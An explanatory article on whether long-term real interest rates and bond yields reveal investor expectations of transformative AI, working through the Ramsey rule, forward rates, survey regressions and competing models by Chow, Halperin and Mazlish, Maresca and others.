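# Whether Financial Markets Reveal Expectations of Transformative AI

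## What markets are being asked to reveal

A government bond promises money on a fixed date, sometimes thirty years away, and what investors will pay for it depends on what they think the world will look like by then. Since 2023 economists have used this to study whether investors expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the world economy, or to end human life, before such bonds fall due. People who expected either would presumably save, borrow and invest differently, which would move prices. Economists disagree about which prices would move and in which direction. They also disagree about whether recent movements have much to do with AI, since ageing populations and government borrowing affect the same prices.

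### Surveys and prices

Researchers usually learn what people expect of AI by asking them, and the answers differ by decades. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts when a commercial AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks and at no more than five times the cost (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The definitions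 differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of twenty years.

Past accuracy helps only a little in choosing between such forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that experts have no track record on this question and that their answers shift with its wording. It also cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous mathematics problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI seems to have solved one as early as September 2026. Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most.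 AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Prices are appealing as evidence of expectations because investors, unlike survey respondents, have money at stake. An investor who pays too much for a thirty-year bond loses money, and anyone who spots the mistake can profit by trading against it. In a January 2023 post that started much of this debate, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that financial markets are often highly effective at pooling what many people know. But a price is a poor substitute for a stated probability, because opinions backed by more money affect it more, and because it combines what investors believe about a future with how much they would value money in it.

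### Two cases of transformative AI

The forecasts above concern what AI systems can do. Bond prices respond to what happens to people's incomes and lives, so an economist needs a definition in those terms. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, begin from an informal one by the writer Holden Karnofsky: transformative AI is AI with at least as profound an effect on humanity's course as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They then divide it into two cases:

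- In the good case AI pursues goals that match human values (researchers call such a system "aligned") and pushes growth in world output above 30% a year.
- In the bad case AI causes the extinction of humanity.

The 30% threshold is about ten times the growth rate of recent decades. At 30% growth, world output would double roughly every two years and eight months, compared with about every 23 years at 3%. Chow and his co-authors call the number a rough approximation, and using 25% or 35% instead would make little difference.

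*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses a looser definition, which covers any AI technology with a large and sustained effect on living standards, through consumption or the risk of extinction. An AI boom that added one percentage point to growth for twenty years might qualify, but it would fall far short of the 30% threshold. Evidence that investors expect such a boom is therefore weak evidence that they expect growth to reach that threshold.

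### Bond prices and yields

If a bond that pays $100 in ten years and nothing before then sells today for $67.56, the buyer earns 4% a year, because $67.56 growing at 4% for ten years becomes $100. That 4% is the bond's yield. If investors become less willing to wait for their money, the price might drop to $61.39, and a new buyer would earn 5% a year. Price and yield always move in opposite directions. The same rise in yield lowers the price of a longer bond more, taking 9% off this bond and 25% off a thirty-year bond of the same kind. Economists quote small changes in yields in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

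Behind the price stands a quantity called the stochastic discount factor, usually written *M*, which is the value today of one extra unit of consumption in each possible future. It is high for futures in which people are poor and low for those in which they are rich. An asset that will pay *Y* has the price

V = E[M × Y],

where E stands for the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. A safe bond that pays one unit of consumption in *h* years has *Y* = 1, so its price is simply E[M], and its yield is E[M]^(−1/h) − 1. This is why Andrews and Farboodi study bonds in preference to shares. A share price can rise because *M* rises or because expected profits do, and the price alone does not separate the two. They also point out that *M* could be exactly zero in the extreme cases: after extinction nobody is left to spend the money, and in a world of unlimited plenty nobody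 needs it.

The yields in the example are nominal, meaning they measure returns in dollars. If prices rise by 2% a year, a 4% nominal yield gives the lender a real return, or gain in purchasing power, of about 2%. Lenders do not know future inflation, so anyone who wants a real yield from an ordinary bond has to estimate the inflation that investors expect and subtract it. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) avoid that step. The US Treasury raises their payments in line with consumer prices, so their yield is already real. Chow and colleagues prefer inflation-linked bonds for this reason, but their data begin only in 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States. The gap between the yields on an ordinary Treasury bond and TIPS of the same length is called breakeven inflation.

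The yields on a shorter and a longer bond imply a forward rate, the interest rate for the years between their maturities. If five-year TIPS yield 1.5% and ten-year TIPS yield 2%, an investor who holds the five-year bond first would need to earn about 2.5% a year over the following five years to match the ten-year bond. That 2.5% is the "five-year, five-year forward" real rate. Forward rates matter here because beliefs about AI include when it will bring change. An investor who expects little change before 2031 and a great deal by 2036 has a view mainly about the later period.

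Economists also use this forward rate as a rough first guide to the natural rate of interest, or r* (pronounced "r-star"). _Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?_ (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) defines r* as the short-term real interest rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. In _Is the neutral rate of interest going to start climbing_ (Eberly, Edelberg and colleagues, 2025), Lukasz Rachel, an economist at University College London, explains it as the rate at which the amount households want to save equals the amount of those savings that firms and governments want to use. Central banks and economists can't observe r* directly, so they have to estimate it.

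### What a long yield contains

A ten-year yield bundles several things together, and beliefs about AI could enter through more than one of them. A standard way to split it is:

nominal yield = expected real short rate + real term premium + expected inflation + inflation risk premium − convenience yield

The expected real short rate is the average short-term real rate that investors expect over the bond's life. It is the natural place to look for beliefs about long-run growth. The real term premium is the extra return investors require for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones, because the long bond's price varies more. It can be negative when investors value long bonds as insurance. The inflation risk premium compensates investors for the risk that inflation differs from what they expect. The convenience yield is the return investors give up to own a very safe asset that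 they can sell at any moment, so it enters with a minus sign. TIPS are harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds, so buyers want extra yield, called a liquidity premium.

In a hypothetical example, a 4.5% nominal yield might consist of 1.5% for expected real short rates, 0.8% for the real term premium, 2.3% for expected inflation and 0.2% for inflation risk, less 0.3% for convenience. TIPS of the same maturity might yield 2.4%, made up of the same 1.5% and 0.8% plus 0.1% because they are harder to sell. Breakeven inflation, the difference between the two yields, would then be 2.1%, although investors expect 2.3%. Treating the whole TIPS yield as the expected real short rate would overstate that rate by 0.9 percentage points.

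Only the total yield can be observed directly. Economists estimate its parts by fitting statistical models to bond prices, and the models differ. Christensen and Rudebusch compare four that all define r* as the average real short rate expected five to ten years ahead. The four estimates have broadly risen and fallen together since 2020, but they span about a percentage point. The split above also assumes that the US government will certainly repay its debt. If investors doubt this, the yield also includes compensation for expected losses, which good news about growth could reduce by improving the government's finances.

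### Shares and the division of income

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. A valuation ratio divides the share's price by a current measure such as annual earnings or dividends per share. The ratio is high when investors expect profits to grow quickly or will accept a low return. The equity premium is the expected return on shares minus the expected return on safe bonds.

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier economic research in which automation can reduce it, so a fall in the labour share is a possible sign of AI's arrival. It also falls when firms raise their markups, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. Unlike everything else defined so far, the labour share records income already paid, so it reflects investors' expectations only indirectly.

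### What a leading indicator has to do

For any of these quantities to serve as an early sign of transformative AI, it has to pass tests of timing, direction and size.

To meet the timing criterion, a quantity must move before the event. Output and employment are poor candidates. Todd found no large effect of AI on either by October 2026, after eighteen months in which AI's abilities had exceeded nearly every forecast. Bond and share prices can move years ahead if investors are paying attention.

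A useful indicator must also move in a predictable direction, because one that could go either way will fit any story afterwards. Share prices don't reliably meet this condition. Chow and colleagues observe that a risk of extinction makes shares worth less, while rapid growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so even rapid growth without catastrophe could push share prices up or down.

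Size is probably the hardest test. The movement has to be larger than those caused by confounds, which are forces other than beliefs about AI that move the same quantity. If investors came to believe in a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, and nothing else changed, E[M] would fall by a tenth and the yield on a ten-year real bond would rise by about 1.1 percentage points. That would be a dramatic change of belief, yet in Rachel's model, the growth of public debt in advanced economies from under 30% of output to about 90% raised r* by about one percentage point. His estimate of r* still fell overall, from around 5% in the 1970s to 0.6%, largely because people spent longer in retirement and growth slowed. These forces act over decades, so it might be possible to distinguish them from a sudden change in beliefs about AI, but not by looking only at the level of a yield on a given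 day.

### The main positions

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish hold that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save. Those rates were low when they first wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was far off or investors were badly underestimating it. Maresca, in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), argues that AI could lower safe interest rates even while growth accelerates. Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar conclusion with an argument in which the gains from AI go to wealthy households that save much of them. Rachel explains interest rates mainly by demography, growth and public debt, and treats AI as one possible future influence. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*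 (2026), look at company spending instead, reasoning that the $380 billion the five largest US technology firms invested in 2025 makes sense only if those firms expect profits to match. Andrews and Farboodi find that bond yields fall around the release of new AI models, which they read as a sign that investors take transformative AI seriously. Christensen and Rudebusch, using much the same release dates, conclude that AI news does not explain the rise in the natural real interest rate (r*) since 2020, and that news about government budgets and monetary policy does not explain much of it either.

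## The case for reading long-term real interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates would be far higher than they are if investors thought transformative AI was likely within the next few decades. They first made this argument in an online post, *AGI and the EMH*, on 10 January 2023. The title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect public information. They turned the post into an academic paper that November and have revised it since, most recently in June 2026, without changing the main claim.

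Households save less when they expect to be much richer or dead. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin compared savings to apples. When fewer apples are on offer, their price rises, and the price of savings is the interest rate.

### From saving to the Ramsey rule

Suppose a household can either consume one more unit today or lend it for a year at the real interest rate r. Consuming it now brings u′(C₀), the extra well-being from one more unit when consumption is C₀. Lending it brings 1 + r units next year, each worth u′(C₁). The household discounts that future benefit by a factor β, slightly below one, because it is impatient, and by s, its chance of surviving the year. It will keep shifting money between the two uses until neither is better:

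u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

Economists call this the Euler equation. It is the bond-pricing rule from the previous section in another form, because β × s × u′(C₁)/u′(C₀) is the stochastic discount factor *M*.

To get numbers out of it, economists usually assume that marginal utility, u′(C), equals C^(−1/σ). Here σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between dates when the interest rate changes. With σ = 1, known as log utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit. If consumption will certainly grow at rate g, taking logarithms of both sides gives the Ramsey rule:

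r = ρ + g/σ, where ρ = −ln β − ln s

(Rates here and below compound continuously.) With log utility and ρ = 1%, the real rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 31% when growth is 30%. In the inflation-linked bond data that Chow and colleagues collected for the original post, real rates had never gone above 5%.

Extinction risk raises interest rates through ρ. A 1% yearly chance of extinction lowers s to 0.99 and so adds about one percentage point to ρ, as if people had become that much more impatient. Chow and his co-authors give an extreme example. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year, and otherwise expects the same income, can borrow $10 at zero interest and expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the interest rate reaches 100%. The effect depends on nobody being left to collect the debt. The prospect of a war or depression that people would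 survive lowers rates instead, because they save more to prepare for it.

Uncertainty about growth also lowers the rate. If next year's consumption growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if consumption is lognormal), the rule becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where Var is the variance of growth. The last term is there because an extra unit is worth most in the futures where people are poor, so they save with those futures in mind. In ordinary times it hardly matters: if growth typically strays from its average by two percentage points, the term comes to 0.02 points under log utility. For transformative AI, where growth might be either 2% or 30%, uncertainty matters a great deal and a bell curve describes it badly.

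Chow and colleagues test whether the rule holds in more complex models. When households cannot insure against losing their income, they save more, which lowers r, but in the simplest model of this kind r responds to growth just as before. The rule also keeps its basic form in models with overlapping generations that each live for two periods. It can fail if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because growth that benefits everyone equally then gives nobody a reason to save less. Extinction risk raises r in all these models. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the appendix to the June 2026 version lists three ways in which expected growth could rise without real yields rising: such comparisons with others, short-sighted consumers, and a growing variety of goods. The link can also fail in models where the gains from AI go mostly to people other than the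 usual buyers of safe bonds.

Faster growth may also push rates up because firms that expect high returns want to borrow and invest more. In a 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that AI would raise firms' demand for capital and that households expecting higher wages might save less. He had already raised his long-run estimate of r* modestly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would let the central bank keep real rates lower for some time. His argument concerns how much the economy can produce without overheating and doesn't address how the expectation of being richer affects saving.

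### A one-in-five chance of 30% growth

The Ramsey rule assumes that people know future growth, but investors do not know when transformative AI will come. Suppose utility is logarithmic, ρ is 1%, and consumption grows by 2% a year for ten years. Growth then either jumps permanently to 30%, with probability *p*, or stays at 2%. What happens to the yield on a thirty-year real bond?

Without the jump, consumption grows by a factor of e^0.6 over thirty years, so an extra unit at the end is worth e^(−0.6) times as much as one today. With the jump, the factor is e^6.2, from ten years at 2% and twenty at 30%. The bond's price averages over the two cases:

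price = e^(−0.3) × [(1 − p) × e^(−0.6) + p × e^(−6.2)]

Converting this to a yearly yield gives

yield = 3% − ln[(1 − p) + p × e^(−5.6)]/30

The second term in the brackets is close to zero because e^(−5.6) is about 0.004, so the yield rises by roughly −ln(1 − *p*)/30, or 0.74 percentage points for *p* = 20% and 2.3 points for *p* = 50%.

These numbers are much smaller than one would expect from the jump from 3% to 31%. A 20% chance of the boom raises average expected growth over the thirty years by 3.7 points. Putting that average into the Ramsey rule would predict an equal rise in the yield, which is five times too much. The yield rises less because people in the AI case end up about 270 times richer than they would otherwise have been, so a bond payment is worth almost nothing to them. With *p* = 20%, the futures without AI account for 99.9% of the bond's price. An investor can therefore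 infer from the price roughly how likely those futures are, but very little about how large the boom would be.

The yield would also rise by almost the same amount whether AI brings riches or extinction. A 20% chance of human extinction in year 10 would raise it by 0.744 points, compared with 0.741 for the same chance of riches. The choice of σ has little effect too. With σ = 2, which halves the response of interest rates to ordinary growth, the two rises become 0.69 and 2.1 points.

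Forward rates add information about timing. In the example with *p* = 20%, the ten-year yield does not move, because nothing happens before year 10. The forward rate for years 10 to 15 rises by 3.3 points, the rate for years 15 to 20 by 0.9, and the rate for the last ten years by 0.14. If investors expected transformative AI around a particular date, the forward curve would have a hump near that date.

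Most forecasters spread their probabilities over many years instead. If AI has a constant chance *h* of arriving each year, the probability that it has not arrived shrinks at rate *h*, and so does the part of the bond's price that comes from futures without AI. The forward rate then settles at the baseline rate plus *h*. It reaches that level at once if AI causes extinction, but takes some years if AI causes a growth boom, since people need time to become rich. In the growth case with *h* = 2%, the forward rate is about 1.5 percentage points above the baseline after five years and 1.9 points after ten.

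### From forecasts to yields

In their January 2023 post, Chow and his co-authors calculated the thirty-year real rate assuming log utility, a rate of time preference (ρ) of 1%, and growth of 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrived, followed by a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. For the arrival dates they used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, smoothed into a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. The calculated rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible.

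They then tried other timelines. The rises they found are close to the average yearly chance of arrival, as the "baseline plus *h*" rule implies:

| Belief at the start of 2023 | Average yearly chance over 30 years | Rise in 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.3% | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 7% | 6.5 points |
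| 50% by 2027 | 13% | 13.0 points |

Varying the chance that AI would be misaligned from 0% to 100% changed the result only from 5.8% to 6.3%. With an added 20% chance that the economy would stagnate by 2053, the rise under Cotra's timeline was still 2.1 percentage points.

Actual yields were far below this. The US thirty-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years, and not much to it arriving within thirty to fifty.

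The last two rows of the table assume that the same yearly chance of arrival continues after 2027 or 2032, which implies a 98% or 88% chance of arrival by 2052. A 50% chance by 2032 and none afterwards would add only 2.3 percentage points to the thirty-year yield, but more than four points to the ten-year yield, which also stood at 1.6% at the end of 2022. So the case against very short timelines does not depend on what happens after 2032, provided one also looks at the ten-year yield.

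A more awkward problem is that the model gave a real rate of 2.8% without AI, when the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attributed this gap to the model's simplicity (it leaves out most precautionary saving, for example) and asked readers to look at the difference between two model results instead of the level. That seems a fair way to show how much beliefs about AI should affect rates. It helps less with inferring investors' beliefs from an actual yield, because that requires knowing what the yield would have been without AI.

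### Whether growth raises real rates in practice

All of this assumes that people save less when they expect to be richer. Chow and colleagues first looked at inflation-linked bonds in Britain, the United States, Canada (from 1991) and Australia (from 1995). They plotted the yield at the end of each year against economic growth over the following ten, fifteen or twenty years. Higher yields tended to precede faster growth. For ten-year bonds at the end of 2022, the fitted line predicted average growth of 2.6% in the US, where the yield was 1.6%, and 0.7% in Britain, where it was −0.2%.

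Those charts contain much less information than the number of dots suggests. The US data up to 2022 contain only two non-overlapping ten-year periods. Growth also tends to move together across the four countries, and ageing populations could have lowered both growth and interest rates over the same years. Chow and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

Their larger test uses surveys by Consensus Economics, a firm that collects professional forecasts. These cover expected growth and inflation over ten years in 89 countries. For countries with inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues used the yields on those bonds. For the wider group they took ordinary ten-year yields and subtracted the surveyed inflation forecasts. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based where possible on the price of insuring the government's debt. They then estimated how many percentage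 points the real rate rises when expected growth rises by one:

| Comparison | Inflation-linked yield: consumption growth | Inflation-linked yield: GDP growth | Ordinary yield less forecast inflation: consumption growth | Ordinary yield less forecast inflation: GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
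| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels, because errors in adjusting for default risk partly cancel out between two observations of the same country. The coefficients on changes average 0.53, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.9, since the coefficient is 1/σ in the Ramsey rule.

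In the regressions on changes, though, growth expectations explain at most 10% of the variation in rates, and often only 1% or 2%. Chow and colleagues also dropped observations in which expected growth had moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to limit the influence of volatile periods. When they restored these observations, the coefficients kept their signs and most remained significant. Still, the main estimates come from small revisions to growth forecasts, so applying them to a jump to 30% growth relies heavily on the theory.

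A positive coefficient does not establish that growth expectations cause the change in rates, because something else, such as a government spending programme, might raise both. The November 2023 paper therefore proposes a third test based on important new patents. The timing of patents presumably has little to do with households' saving, so if a burst of them raises expected growth and real rates rise too, expected growth is more plausibly the cause. The paper's introduction says that the regressions confirm the link, but its section on patents contains no coefficients and describes the work as in progress. The abstract of the December 2024 version, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), still says that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 results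 more cautiously, as positive correlations between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth, which is about as much as the survey regressions support.

The evidence on extinction risk is even less direct, because nobody has a reliable record of how that risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically shortens life to about sixty years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see, though neither study measured interest rates.

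### Studies that find a weak link

A number of economists have looked for the same relationship and found little. Andrews and Farboodi list five studies that report a modest or negative link between growth and real rates. Among them are Hamilton, Harris, Hatzius and West (2016), who studied the Federal Reserve's policy rate, Lunsford and West (2019), who studied safe real rates in the United States, and Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Low for So Long?*. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) went back to 1311 and used interest rates on long loans. As Tyler Cowen (2024), in *Cowen’s Third Law, illustrated*, reports, they concluded that productivity and demography are not convincing drivers of real rates over long spans. (Cowen's "third law" is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong.)

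These older findings still matter in current arguments. In September 2026 Stephen Miran, a former Federal Reserve governor, attributed high real rates to coming rapid growth. The economist Menzie Chinn questioned this in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026), citing a chart from Hamilton and his co-authors.

Chow and colleagues have two main replies. One is that studies using short-term rates may find no relationship between real rates and growth because they mix two opposite effects. Over a year or two, prices and wages adjust slowly, so a central bank that raises interest rates also slows the economy. High real rates then go with low growth, the reverse of what the Ramsey rule implies. Over ten years or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and expected growth should raise real rates.

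Chow and colleagues also reply that most of these studies measure real rates badly. Most historical bonds are nominal, so researchers have to estimate expected inflation, and they commonly do this by projecting past inflation forward. In Chow and colleagues' example from September 2023, US inflation over the previous year had been 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Projecting the past figure forward would have put the real rate one percentage point too low. Default risk also distorts older data. Schmelzing's historical series shows real rates jumping during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to fear that governments would not repay.

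The point about horizon is persuasive against studies of policy rates and other short-term rates, but not against Rogoff and his co-authors, who used long-term rates. The measurement point does apply to them, but it is weaker than it first appears. Random errors in the measured real rate make a relationship harder to detect without changing its slope on average. To turn a truly positive slope into a zero or negative one, the errors would have to be correlated with growth. That is possible, since inflation and growth both swing in recessions, but someone would need to show it.

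The two sides may also disagree less than their tone suggests. At a slope of about 0.5, a one-point fall in a country's expected growth should lower its real rate by half a point, an effect that changes in demography or public debt could easily hide. Matthew Klein, who writes the economics newsletter *The Overshoot*, notes that US real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, but one boom can't settle the matter. None of these samples includes anything like a national economy growing at 30% a year because of new technology. A weak relationship in the past is therefore compatible with a large response to transformative AI, and the regressions with positive coefficients do not prove that such a response would come. For growth on that scale, the argument rests mainly on the claim that people who expect to be vastly richer will not want to save.

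### Better goods and the value of an extra dollar

Nicholas Decker disputes that claim in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 guest post on Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's blog *Marginal Revolution*. He points out that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and far better. If AI greatly improves goods while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now. People might then save more to spend later, and interest rates could fall as AGI arrives.

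Cowen does not appear to share that conclusion. In a newspaper column, he predicted that AI would raise real rates for a considerable period.

Whether Decker's mechanism works depends on σ and on how statisticians measure prices. Suppose well-being depends on quality times quantity, q × C, and the price index misses an improvement in quality. An extra unit of measured consumption is then worth q^(1−1/σ) × C^(−1/σ). With log utility (σ = 1), the exponent on q is zero, so better quality makes people happier without changing the value of an extra dollar. When σ is below one, better quality makes an extra dollar less valuable, so Decker's effect appears only when σ is above one. The average coefficient of 0.53 in the survey regressions implies a σ of 1.9. On that estimate, large quality gains that the price index missed could push rates down. If the index captured them, they would count as ordinary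 growth and the Ramsey rule would apply as before.

Wholly new goods raise a similar problem. The November 2023 paper cites the economist Philip Trammell, who shows that a steady supply of new goods can keep marginal utility high even as consumption grows without limit. Investors who expected this would have no reason to save less. A commenter on a forum version of the objection, *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, gives what is probably the best reply. New goods have historically softened the fall in marginal utility without reversing it, and most investors who expected AI to make them rich would probably expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. On this view, low rates are still evidence that investors do not expect AGI soon, though weaker evidence than the original post implied. The objection also does not apply to extinction, because new goods are no reason to save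 for a year in which nobody is alive.

### What a yield of 2.75% leaves open

By the end of March 2026, the US thirty-year real yield had risen to 2.75%. Halperin told the Mercatus Center interviewer that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He said it was nothing like what one would see if investors shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco.

How much the 2.75% yield rules out depends on what the yield would be without AI. If that baseline were 2%, the remaining 0.75 points would correspond to a 20% chance of transformative AI within thirty years, using the formula −ln(1 − p)/30. A baseline of 1% would imply a 41% chance, and a baseline of zero 56%. With the 3% baseline of the worked example, the formula would give no positive probability. Nobody can observe the baseline, and any term premium in the yield adds to the uncertainty, so the same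 yield is compatible with investors disregarding AI or taking the prospect quite seriously.

Shorter timelines are harder to reconcile with a thirty-year yield of 2.75%. A steady 7% yearly chance of arrival, which gives about even odds within ten years, adds some 6.5 points to the yield, so the baseline would have to be nearly −4%. Halperin similarly thinks yields are strong evidence against growth of 10% or 30% in the near future, but he would not try to infer an expectation of 5% growth from them. Moving from 2% to 5% growth would raise the real rate by three points under log utility, or 1.6 points at the slope in the survey data. By his account, long-term rates had already risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

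## How AI could raise growth and lower safe interest rates

The calculations so far treat everyone as one household whose consumption grows as fast as the economy. But if the gains from AI go to some people while others buy most of the safe bonds, the economy could grow very fast even though the bond buyers expect to become poorer. They would then save more, which would push the safe rate down. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this in 2026. In a model from the same year by Ricardo Caballero of MIT, the safe rate is low because of the people who gain from AI.

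### Workers who can only buy bonds

In Maresca's 2026 model, the households that matter most for the safe rate live on wages. In a passage from Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, he describes them as people who "do not have access to risky capital markets". They can save in safe bonds but cannot buy shares in the firms that will profit from AI. Other households own those shares.

In one model, AI automates most human labour. Output grows faster, but wages fall and the gains go to the owners of capital. People who live on wages expect to consume less in future, so they save more now, "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", and put all of that saving into bonds. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year in the baseline results, while the safe rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. At 11%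 growth, the Ramsey rule with a single household, log utility and ρ = 1% would instead give a safe rate of 12%.

An invented example shows how the two answers can differ by so much. Suppose workers consume 60 today and shareholders 40, for a total of 100. After ten years of 11% growth, the total is about 300. If the workers' share has fallen to 15%, they consume 45, a decline of 2.9% a year. The Ramsey rule applied to workers alone gives a rate of 1% − 2.9% = −1.9%. Shareholders' consumption grows from 40 to 255, or 18.5% a year, and they would borrow at any rate up to 19.5%.

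The example also shows how far workers' share of the economy must fall to lower their interest rate. Their consumption grows at the economy's growth rate plus the growth rate of their share, which is negative here. For their interest rate to be below the 3% that goes with ordinary 2% growth, their share must shrink at a yearly rate greater than the increase in growth. With 11% growth, it has to drop from 60% to under 24% within ten years. With the 30% growth that defines the good case of transformative AI, it has to drop below 4%, because even a small share of such an economy would make workers rich. The mechanism is therefore easier to believe for a large boom than for a gigantic one. It also depends on what workers can consume rather than on their wages, so a government could undo it by taxing AI profits and giving workers a modest part of them.

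The shareholders' behavior is harder to explain. In the two-group example, workers can lend only to shareholders, who would compete to borrow at any rate below 19.5% and so push the rate up. The safe rate can stay near zero only if something stops them. They might face a limit on borrowing, or they might fear losing everything if they borrow heavily to own AI capital and AI disappoints. The equity premium is their reward for bearing that risk. With a safe rate near zero and a premium of 20%, money in shares would grow about sixfold in ten years on average, while money in bonds would barely grow. So the high return that Chow and colleagues expect from rapid growth still exists in this economy, but it goes to shareholders.

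Maresca also finds that AI would lower bond yields only slightly at every maturity, even if it spreads very quickly. If he is right, long-term yields would barely respond to the prospect of AI, and observers could learn little from either rising yields, which are usually read as the sign of AI, or falling ones.

The result depends on the assumption that worried workers cannot buy shares, which is partly realistic. Share ownership is highly concentrated, and *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) adds that founders and early investors hold much of the equity in AI, while some of the firms that will profit may not exist yet. Even people with a brokerage account can therefore buy only partial protection. However, many workers already own shares through their pensions, and anyone worried about automation could quickly move their savings from a bank deposit into a share fund. The buyers of thirty-year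 government bonds also include pension funds, insurers and wealthy investors, most of whom own shares too. Workers who cannot buy shares therefore seem more likely to determine the interest rate on bank deposits than the yield on thirty-year TIPS.

Extinction risk still pushes rates up in this setting, and the thirty-year bond from the previous section shows how the two forces combine. With a 20% chance that AI arrives in year 10, the yield is

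yield = 3% − ln(0.8 + 0.2 × R)/30

where R is what bond buyers would consume in year 30 without AI, divided by what they consume with it. When AI made them about 270 times richer, R was close to zero and the yield rose by 0.74 percentage points. If AI instead leaves them at today's living standard, R is 1.8 and the yield falls by 0.5 points. If it halves their living standard, R is 3.6 and the yield falls by 1.4 points.

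Extinction counts as R = 0. If a fraction *q* of the AI outcomes end in extinction, R shrinks to (1 − *q*) × R, and the yield rises only when *q* exceeds 1 − 1/R. That threshold is 45% if bond buyers' living standards stagnate in the outcomes without extinction, and 73% if AI halves them. Investors could therefore expect AI to lead to either extinction or stagnant or falling living standards, and the yield could still be about the same as it would have been without AI.

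### A race to own capital

A year earlier, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. All households in that model are identical, and each can hold both capital and bonds. When AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces every human worker. The total amount of labour stays the same, but each household's claim on it now depends on how much capital it owned at that moment:

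claim on AI labour ∝ (own capital / average capital)^λ

The parameter λ measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0 every household gets an equal share, as in the case Chow and colleagues studied, but without extinction. At λ = 1 a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and at λ = 2 it gets 21% more.

Capital therefore earns its ordinary return plus a chance of a larger claim on what used to be wages, for ever. A bond earns only interest, so nobody will hold one unless the interest makes up for the missing claim. Maresca took arrival dates from Cotra's forecasts and from the forecasting website Metaculus, which gave AI a higher chance of arriving soon. The rates in the model's first year are:

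| Arrival dates | λ | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
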